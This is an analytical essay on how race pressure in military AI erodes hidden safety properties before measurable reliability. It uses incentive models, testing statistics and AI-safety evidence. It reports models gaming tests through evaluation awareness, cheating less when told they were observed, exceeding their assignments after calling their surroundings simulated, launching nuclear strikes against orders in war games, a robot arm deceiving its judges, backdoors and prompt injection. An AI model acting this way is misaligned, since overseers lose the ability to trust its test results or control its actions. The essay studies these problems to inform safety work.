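# Why competitive pressure erodes unobservable safety properties before visible reliability in military AI

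## The argument and the terms it needs

Military AI is software that armed forces use to find targets, steer vehicles, sort intelligence or advise commanders. Much of it learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. States compete over it, and a good deal of writing on the subject warns that this competition will make it less safe. A more specific version of the warning holds that competition first erodes the safety properties that tests and field results do not show, while the performance that buyers can measure holds up.

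Suppose an army orders a strike drone. In trials, the drone flies a hundred sorties against vehicles on a test range and hits every one. The army now knows its hit rate, flight range, launch time and price. No one has tested what an enemy engineer could read from the memory of a drone captured intact, or whether he could send it back against the army. Nor has anyone tested what the drone does if it loses its radio link halfway to the target, or when it flies over scenes missing from its training images, such as a flooded town or a column of refugees. It may do well on all of these tests, but the trial record would be the same if it did badly.

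The drone is hypothetical, but the gap it illustrates is real. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, when eight jets crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing had not caught what the software would do when the jets crossed it.

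An army that fears a rival wants working drones soon. It can see whether drones hit their targets, so it pays for hits, and the builder who delivers accurate drones early gets the next order. Preparing a drone for capture, lost links and unfamiliar scenes takes engineers and months, and doesn't change anything the army measures. When the rival's progress shortens the schedule, the builder loses least by dropping that work. The resulting drone hits targets as well as before but is worse in ways that may stay unknown until an enemy captures one. Below, *race pressure* means the added reward for being early or ahead that comes from a rival's progress.

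### Visible reliability and three hidden properties

*Visible reliability* is the rate, measurable by the buyer, at which a system does its intended job in tests and ordinary use. A *hidden safety property* is a safety property that whoever buys, approves or rewards the system cannot see when deciding.

Older vocabulary does not cleanly separate visible reliability from unobservable safety properties. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call an AI system safe if it reliably works as intended and secure if it has limited potential for misuse or subversion. That definition of "safe" suits their general discussion of companies but is too broad here. It covers both the drone's hits on the range and its conduct over the flooded town, although only the hits are measured.

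The argument depends mostly on three hidden properties. The first, *resistance to misuse*, is how well a system withstands capture, hijacking or diversion to purposes its owner has not authorised. An enemy might break into a drone's software, feed it false position signals, or learn its habits and bait it into a predictable mistake. Capturing a rifle gives an enemy only that rifle, but Scharre points out that identical weapons share identical flaws, so an enemy who can subvert one drone can probably subvert every drone of that type.

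*Goal stability* is whether a system still pursues the intended objective in conditions unlike those of its training and testing. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a well-known laboratory example. Researchers trained a software agent to run obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, which in training produced the same behavior as seeking the coin. A military drone could fail in the same way. If every enemy vehicle on the training range has its engine running, the drone may learn to strike the warmest object in view. It would score perfectly on the range, but on a winter road the warmest object may be an ambulance. A better sensor would not correct the drone's goal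 and would only help it find the ambulance faster.

Goal stability is one part of *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and operators intend. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that militaries set pass marks for alignment, such as no breaches of certain constraints in extensive testing. It concedes that complete assurance is arguably impossible for a system in an open-ended environment. *Assurance* here means independently checkable evidence that a system has a required property. For example, a perfect hit rate on a test range provides assurance only that the system hits targets on that range.

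*Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system and correct or stop it, including in rare situations. Scharre splits control over an autonomous system into two abilities: the operator can predict what the system will do, including where it will fail, and can step in when it fails anyway. His main military example is the Patriot air-defence missile in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries fought eleven engagements and brought down friendly aircraft in two of them, a rate of 18 percent that Army investigators called unacceptable. But sixty batteries stood in a theatre where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were millions of possible encounters, and measured against those the failure was extremely rare. The weapon seems far more reliable to a buyer who looks at the second figure. In Scharre's account, two incidents did not become many because the crews could regain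 control and halt the system. A fully autonomous version might have gone on firing. The example is imperfect because part of the problem was visible beforehand, when Patriot batteries repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

The three properties overlap. A hijacked model and a misaligned one may behave alike, as CNAS observes, and many of the same tools detect both. The argument depends less on which label a failure gets than on whether anyone with money or authority could have foreseen it.

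### Hidden from whom, until when, and at what price

A property can be hidden from one party and visible to another. The developer knows which tests its engineers skipped, while the buyer reads a summary and a regulator may read even less. Operators learn a system's quirks after a few months in the field, and an enemy that has captured several drones may know more about their resistance to tampering than the ministry that bought them. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know about a flaw, because a model with the wrong objective can pass every test if that objective produces the right behaviour under test conditions. The definition above concerns what is hidden from the party that gives the reward, because that party's ignorance distorts the incentives.

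It also applies at a specific time, when the decision is made. The F-22's fault was invisible until the aircraft first flew across the International Date Line, when it became obvious. A property discovered a week after a contract decision is hidden for that contract, though perhaps not for the next one.

A safety property can also go unobserved because a programme skips the tests that would reveal it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites a US government investigation of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to land like a helicopter. The programme had planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition known as vortex ring state, but ran only 33 under schedule pressure. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. Running the other 70 planned tests would have supplied the missing information.

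So "cannot see" can mean that no known test would reveal the property, in which case only research can help, or that a test exists but nobody has run it, in which case a rule or funding might be enough. Military systems are also harder to test than most civilian products. In Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argues that developers can try out self-driving cars on public roads, but military testing cannot really replicate what the enemy will do.

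### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument needs five things to be true of a given property.

1. The people who give the reward cannot see the property when they give it.
2. The property costs time, money or performance.
3. Competition raises the reward for what those people can see.
4. Failure comes late, or rarely, or to somebody else.
5. No independent body supplies the missing signal.

If all five conditions hold, builders under race pressure will invest less in the property than they would without the race. If one fails, the conclusion weakens in a way that depends on which one it is. If the property requires no resources, builders have no reason to cut it. If competition does not raise the visible reward, builders may still neglect the property, but not because of the race.

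The closest early source for the set is Askell and colleagues, who write about companies rather than armies. They argue that buyers who know how safe a product is will pay more for a safer one, but when buyers cannot tell, the maker has a reason to underinvest in safety. Airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and complex machine-learning models are no easier to judge. Responsible development also takes money and time for data, testing and research, and it sometimes reduces performance, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving car. Some of the harm from unsafe products falls on people who never bought them, such as pedestrians endangered by a car's faulty brakes. Market forces, liability law and regulation ordinarily counter these incentives, but Askell and colleagues think all three are weaker for AI than for most industries.

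Some of the argument's premises are stronger for weapons, and others are less certain. Much of the harm from an unsafe weapon falls on civilians in another country, who have no say in the purchase. But some falls on the buyer's own troops, as happened with the Patriot, and they belong to the same organisation that places the next order.

The fifth premise, that there is no independent check, looks most secure between states. Regulators can impose automatic trading halts on stock exchanges when prices collapse, but Scharre writes that war has no arbiter to call "time out". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly treats regulation as a sometimes workable way to slow such races inside a sovereign state and a difficult one outside it. This supports the argument less than it first appears to, because a government does not need its enemy's permission to inspect its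 own drones. The premise therefore has to hold within each state as well, and whether it does depends on particular institutions.

Competition does not always reward speed. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, since late entrants can copy and learn, and they describe their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Direct behavioural evidence is also thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but carried a growing private risk of a setback. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. The share of Unsafe choices did not differ between maximum risks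 of 60 and 90 percent, and a player's taste for risk did not predict it. In exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. This fits the idea of race pressure but cannot establish it, because every pair raced under the same competitive rules and there was no comparison group without a race. The players also knew that Unsafe was risky, so the game has no hidden safety property.

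### The weak claim and the strong claim

People often use the same wording for two different claims. The weak claim is that hidden safety properties get less time, money or attention under race pressure than they otherwise would. The strong claim is that they suffer these cuts before visible reliability does.

The five premises support the weak claim but not quite the strong one, because a builder in a hurry may skimp on everything. The strong claim also requires that the buyer would quickly notice a drop in visible reliability and punish it, so that the builder protects the hit rate for as long as possible and makes cuts elsewhere. This is plausible for a drone that flies every day, but much less so for a weapon that sits in storage for ten years, because its hit rate is nearly as hidden as anything else about it.

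The two claims also need different evidence. A skipped security review is evidence for the weak claim only if a rival's progress was the reason for skipping it. The Osprey is a doubtful example because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Evidence for the strong claim must show that the hidden property declined while the visible one held within the same programme. Such evidence is hard to find because, by definition, nobody was recording the hidden property at the time. Most of what is known about it comes from investigations after an accident, which leave out programmes where a cut did no harm and those where nobody cut anything. With a new technology, the property may never have existed, so "erosion" can only mean that its builders put in less effort than they otherwise would have.

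According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), competition can lead sensible actors to a collectively unsafe result, but it does not always reduce safety, and its effects need to be established in each setting.

### Where the argument comes from

Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) is an early statement of part of this argument. He argues that superiority is not the same as security, because deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, and because new technology soon spreads to others whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded. He wants the Pentagon to design systems to limit the damage when they fail, as well as for efficacy and efficiency, which is close to asking for unobservable safety properties. But his summary describes a different mechanism, in which loss of control comes from complexity, novelty and the growing number of interactions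 between systems, and would happen even to a military that never compromised on safety.

Scharre focuses on the corner-cutting. In a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, excerpted by CNAS (2019), he argued that the main danger for each country was less that it would fall behind than that the perception of a race would make everyone rush unsafe systems into use. He develops this argument in the 2021 article, which he opens by denying that there is an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in military spending by two or more rivals, meaning above 10 percent a year when 4 to 5 percent is normal. He then cites an estimate that the US spent 5 billion dollars on military AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. That figure is a share of spending and Wallace's test concerns growth, but the inference is fair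 enough, because even doubling so small an item in a year would raise the total by less than 1 percent.

This denial does little to weaken the argument. Race pressure depends on a reward for being ahead, which can exist without runaway budgets. Scharre also thinks that states are in a security dilemma, where one side's precautions make the other less secure, and that talk of a race can be enough to make them hurry. His doubts about the mechanism matter more. He argues that militaries want weapons they can trust and forces they can control, and that they often accept bulkier, heavier or less convenient equipment to make it robust. But he thinks slow bureaucracies can rush too. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment and still went into production before its first test flight.

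Scharre fears "accident-prone" systems, but the argument here is narrower and concerns safety properties that buyers cannot observe. Accidents are often visible. If races mainly produced weapons that crash, buyers would find out, though only after terrible harm, and could demand better. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, combines the two concerns when it describes racing developers as more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems".

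*Off Target* narrows the argument more clearly to what tests miss. It warns that misalignment "can be invisible during development". It also says that AI companies compete for valuations that depend on "visible measures of model superiority", which makes it hard for them to justify moving scarce talent and computing power to alignment, and that outsiders can hardly judge whether a company's efforts are adequate. The passage contains most of the five premises, but it is about the companies that build the models, not the armies that buy them. It describes underinvestment without saying that visible reliability holds up in the meantime.

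## Why some safety properties stay out of sight

An army may pay for trials to find out how safe a weapon is and still not know. The failure may be rare, an enemy may choose when to cause it, the trials may leave out the conditions that matter, or the system may act differently because it is being tested. More trials help a great deal with rare failures but less with failures an enemy causes, and they can mislead when a system detects that it is being tested.

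### Rare triggers

Take the strike drone with its hundred clean sorties. Suppose that on any sortie it has a small chance *p* of a disaster, such as attacking a friendly vehicle, and that one sortie has no bearing on the next. The chance of a clean sortie is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean sorties in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

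(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 article by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

A hundred sorties without a disaster therefore put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 percent on the disaster rate. Three hundred lower the bound only to about 1 percent, so a drone that attacks a friendly vehicle once in 150 sorties could still pass. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean sorties, or about eight years of flying at ten a day. The hit rate takes far fewer sorties to estimate. If the drone had hit 90 of its 100 targets, its true rate would probably lie within about six points of 90 percent. An army can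 therefore learn most of what it wants to know about accuracy, but very little about rare disasters, from the same trial.

The count also means little unless someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, tells readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harms when they report none. For example, a test range that records only hits would not show that a drone had locked on to an ambulance for two seconds before it found its target.

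However, an upper bound is not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should also use their prior knowledge, and that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in later decisions. An army that has flown a nearly identical drone for ten years may reasonably trust the new one more than 3/*n* alone would justify. Analysts have much less prior knowledge about a newly trained neural network.

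The derivation fails if the trials are not independent. When the computers on eight F-22s failed at the date line, all eight aircraft had hit the same fault in the same software, so they amounted to one trial. The derivation also fails if conditions change, because *p* is the failure rate under the conditions of the trials. If the drone fails whenever it flies over floodwater but the test range is dry, 30,000 sorties without a failure would still yield a bound of 1 in 10,000. Strictly, a software update also restarts the count, since the old sorties tested a different system.

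### Patriot in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews did their main job very well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defence, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. The batteries engaged all nine. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

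The same system killed three allied aircrew. According to The Register (2004), a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on 2 April. The batteries had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

Over the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and the enemy fired nine missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though dividing the two figures gives about 4,600. Patriot ran largely on automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense under heavy missile attack, when nearly everything inbound is hostile and hesitation can get people killed, but it makes much less sense when nearly everything in the sky is friendly,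 because even a very small error rate then leads to the deaths of friendly pilots.

The rule of three shows how hard it would have been to measure that rate beforehand. If batteries and friendly aircraft had one million possible encounters, which is a low estimate, two shootdowns make a rate of two in a million. To rule out a rate that high, testers would have needed about 1.5 million encounters without a shootdown, which is more than any test programme could fly.

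But the weakness behind the rate was already known. Coalition aircraft carried transponders that identify them as friendly by answering a coded radio query. The board found that this equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) covers an Army briefing which reported that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, while some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

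It was partly foreseeable that most aircraft Patriot encountered would be friendly. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol observed that the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. Patriot is good evidence that a weapon can excel at a task people measure while failing at one they don't, but it is weaker evidence that the failure was undetectable and no evidence that competition caused it.

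### Enemies who choose the trigger

The rule of three treats each trial as a random draw from the conditions a system will meet. But an enemy deliberately looks for the condition that makes the system fail, and once he finds it he can use it again.

An AI model that resists nearly every prompt injection attack in testing can still be likely to fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will obey them instead of its user. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its leading model, Astra withstood 99.79 percent of such attacks in internal tests. If each try has an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand tries has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker might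 do better by learning from his failures, or worse if his tries are so alike that they all fail together.

Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, estimated the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. The estimate was 8.5 percent for Astra, against 27.0 percent for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement, but the benchmark consisted of 1,810 known attacks, and the next attacker may devise a new one. Resistance to misuse has no single measure comparable to a hit rate, because it depends on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and what the attacker already knows about the system.

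An enemy with access to a model's training can also plant a fault and choose what triggers it, and CNAS reports that such faults have survived standard safety training. Anyone who knows the trigger has good reason to save it for a war, so years of peacetime service without incident may mean only that nobody has yet had cause to use it.

### Conditions missing from the tests

Engineers can test conventional software, and they can also trace the rules in its code to work out what it will do in a case they have never tried. They mostly cannot do this with neural networks. CNAS explains that a network's behaviour emerges from the interaction of as many as trillions of learned numbers, which nobody can read as a set of rules. Developers therefore have to rely on tests, which cannot cover everything. In a December 2026 statement reproduced in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности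 ИИ* (2026), OpenAI said it wants to know how models will behave "across far more situations than we can ever test".

A wrong goal can remain hidden in that gap. In the coin experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent received 10 points for getting the coin and no reward for anything else.

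In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent that pursued the coin would have earned the same points as one that just went right. Going right was apparently easier to learn. The levels varied in other ways, which made the agent good at running and jumping. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still run and jump well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

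Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, a term they adopted from other researchers, and distinguish it from incompetence. Their formal definition uses two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes through a new environment. *p*agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and *p*dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is a device with no goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but still acts as if it is pursuing a goal, meaning that, on average, *p*agt(τ) > *p*dev(τ).

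The failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skill. It also requires a proxy that matches the goal in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet. An army that insists on trials in many landscapes gets the skill, and it also gets the proxy if every target in those landscapes shares another feature, such as the warm engines in the earlier example.

The researchers found the same thing in mazes. They trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the researchers could not have learned whether the agent relied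 on colour or shape by watching it find yellow lines.

Sometimes a network learns a mix of goals rather than a single wrong one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained with cheese in or near one corner of the maze, and found that it went to that corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. A tester who happened to try only mazes where it went to the cheese would have passed it.

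Once somebody knows what to vary, a small change to training can fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the coin agent by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept using location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

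These researchers knew what to vary because they had designed the task to cause the failure. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Hubinger had proposed such a navigation task in 2019 as a way to induce it. The experiments therefore show that a capable system can pass every test with the wrong goal, but not how often this happens to systems that nobody has set up to fail. A weapons tester also doesn't know in advance which coincidence in the training data to break.

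CNAS gives this as the reason misalignment can stay invisible until a system is in use. In its other example, the test itself was misleading. Developers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by rewarding it whenever human judges, watching through a camera, approved. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A buyer watching through the same camera would have approved too. CNAS expects hidden misalignment to surface more readily in war, where conditions change quickly and enemies try to disrupt the system.

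### Systems that behave differently under test

Unlike the coin agent, large language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and this *evaluation awareness* can change what they do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive on an analyst's isolated computer and attacks when it reaches a real target. The comparison suggests more intent than the evidence supports, but testers face a similar problem.

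Models' awareness that they are being tested has risen quickly. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

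OpenAI's system card for Astra gives more recent figures. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, against 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6 percent. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks in simulation, evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It had appeared in 0.76 percent of the original traffic, which came from several models.

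Anthropic examines the model's internals as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32 percent. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. These percentages also come from different tests and definitions, so readers cannot use them to rank the companies.

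A model's answers may be a poor guide to what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six openly available models. A simple statistical probe of each model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the probe's reading barely predicted which answers did. A score of 0.7 is modest, and a distinction inside a model need not affect what it does. Still, a tester who counts only explicit remarks could easily undercount how often a model recognises a test.

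One fear is that models behave well in tests and worse afterwards. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is consistent with this. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns a single artificial task.

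OpenAI's researchers found the reverse when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although they remarked on being tested far more often there. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8 percent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one. The test and real cases matched only approximately. But if the finding holds, some safety scores may be too low, so a buyer cannot simply mark every score down.

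A model can also mistake reality for a test. In simulated cyber exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute ran for the OpenAI card, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment and often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated. The institute noted that in earlier real security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions. An armed force would have particular reason to worry about a planning system that mistook a real operation for an exercise.

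Little of this evidence comes from military systems, and much of it is from contrived scenarios. CNAS accepts that critics have reasonably called some of these scenarios unrealistic, and that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in use. Evaluation awareness probably does not arise in the image-recognition software of a simple drone, but it matters for the language models that armed forces want for intelligence and planning. The closest evidence for those models comes from war games. Help Net Security describes one study in which all five models tested escalated conflicts while playing national decision-makers, and a later study of twelve models in which some launched nuclear strikes contrary to orders. A model that detects it is in a game may launch strikes more or less readily than it would in a real crisis, and we cannot tell which from the number of strikes alone.

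## How competition moves effort from unmeasured to measured qualities

When an army cannot tell whether a drone resists tampering, the builder's engineers might still work on tamper resistance out of pride or habit, since the army's inability to check does not by itself give the builder a reason to neglect it. Economists have worked out that rewarding one kind of work draws effort away from another mainly when the two compete for the same people and time.

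### One reward, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Earlier models of pay could not capture this disagreement because they gave the worker only one task, and pay also affects how a worker divides attention when there are two.

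In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for whatever it can measure. The employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. If the employer cannot measure the task, it can use only the second method.

Suppose a homeowner wants a contractor to be careful, which is hard to measure, and to finish on time, which is easy to measure. The job is worthless if the contractor takes no care, and he can move his time freely between the two goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then contains no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk. They think this helps explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify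 and check quality. An army in a race offers a large reward for finishing early even though, like the homeowner, it cannot check how careful the work was.

The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, because they enjoy it up to a point. Otherwise the fixed payment would produce no work.

### A worked example

Let *m* be the drone builder's effort on measured performance and *h* its effort on a hidden property. The buyer pays *b* for each unit of *m*. The builder also gets *d* from each unit of *h*, which might come from its engineers' pride or its fear of a lawsuit. Effort costs (*m*² + *h*²)/2 + *g*·*m*·*h*, where *g* measures how much work on one task raises the cost of the other. The builder therefore maximises

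*b*·*m* + *d*·*h* − (*m*² + *h*²)/2 − *g*·*m*·*h*

It keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives *b* = *m* + *g*·*h* and *d* = *h* + *g*·*m*. Solving the two equations gives

*m* = (*b* − *g*·*d*)/(1 − *g*²) and *h* = (*d* − *g*·*b*)/(1 − *g*²)

| Relation between the tasks | *g* | *d* | *b* | *m* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
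| They compete | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They are independent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| They compete, and *h* earns more | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

In the first three rows, the builder's return on hidden work stays the same, but the builder abandons that work because the extra effort on *m* makes each unit of *h* harder to produce. Above *b* = 2, the formula gives a negative *h*, which has no meaning here, so *h* stays at zero.

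Measured performance triples in those rows, but a real race also shortens schedules. If *b* rises from 1 to 1.5 and haste doubles the cost of all effort, both efforts are half of what the second row shows. Then *m* is 0.67, the same as before the race, and *h* is 0.17. The army would see no change in its trials, although the builder had cut three quarters of its hidden work. If haste doubles costs but *b* stays at 1, both efforts fall to 0.33, so the builder cuts both equally. Time pressure alone therefore doesn't support the strong claim that hidden properties suffer first, which holds only if the race raises the reward for visible results.

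The result also depends on *g*. When *g* is zero, a higher *b* doesn't change *h*. When *g* is negative, good engineering serves both purposes, so a higher *b* increases *h*. A single drone could contain all of these cases. Encrypting its memory against capture takes engineers away from targeting and doesn't improve the hit rate. Tidy, well-documented code might make the drone both more accurate and harder to hijack. Nobody can settle the sign of *g* from theory, so the argument has to be made separately for each property.

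Raising *d* to 2 increases *h* to 1.33 but lowers measured performance somewhat. If *b* goes from 1 to 2, raising *d* from 1 to just 1.5 is enough to keep *h* at 0.67. But a buyer who wants to pay for *h* needs some evidence of it.

### Why buyers do not simply pay less for what they see

A sensible army would anticipate all this. It may not know how much hidden work a particular builder has done, but it can know that large bonuses for accuracy discourage such work. Suppose each unit of *m* is worth *B* to the army and each unit of *h* is worth *A*. With this cost function, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes

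*b* = (*B* − *g*·*A*)/(1 + *r*·σ²·(1 − *g*²))

Here *r* is the builder's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. If the builder does not mind risk, the denominator is 1. With *A* = *B* = 2 and *g* = 0.5, the best *b* is then 1, so the army should pay only half of what measured performance is worth to it. The combined gain of army and builder is 2.67 when *b* is 1, 2.5 when *b* is 1.5, and 2 when *b* is 2.

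Holmstrom and Milgrom describe other remedies. An employer can forbid competing activities, and they suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. On this view, an armed force's review rules substitute for incentives it cannot provide, and it loses that substitute when it suspends the rules to go faster. An employer can also split the job, giving one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and another the tasks that are easiest, with strong bonuses only for the second worker. A separate team could protect a drone's memory against capture. It would have more trouble with goal stability, because the same training produces both the drone's accuracy and its goals.

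A buyer can protect *h* without seeing it, so we still have to explain why *b* stays too high. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) offers an explanation using a model of employers competing for talented staff. The model is mainly about banks, where trading profits are easy to measure but avoiding excessive risk is not. Its main example uses the same cost function as the table.

If employers could recognise talent, competition would raise only fixed salaries, and bonuses would stay at the best level. When they cannot, a higher salary attracts everybody, while a higher bonus rate appeals most to people who expect to earn large bonuses. Banks therefore raise bonus rates to attract talented staff and keep the others from applying for the same contract. Each bank then loses some of the unmeasured work, but if only one bank cut its bonuses, it would lose its best people. Sandy Weill, the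 former head of Citigroup, gave much the same explanation to the US inquiry into the financial crisis.

With many competing employers, the bonus rate *b* for talented workers satisfies

*w*(*b*\*) − *w*(*b*) = (*B* − *b*)·Δθ

where *w* is the combined gain, *b*\* is the best bonus and Δθ is how much more measured output a talented worker produces for the same effort. In the drone example, *b*\* is 1. If Δθ is one third, competition raises the talented workers' bonus to 1.5 and halves their hidden effort. (This equilibrium exists only if at least two thirds of workers are of the less talented kind.) A larger gap pushes *b* closer to 2 but never all the way, so this sort of competition does not quite eliminate hidden effort in the example.

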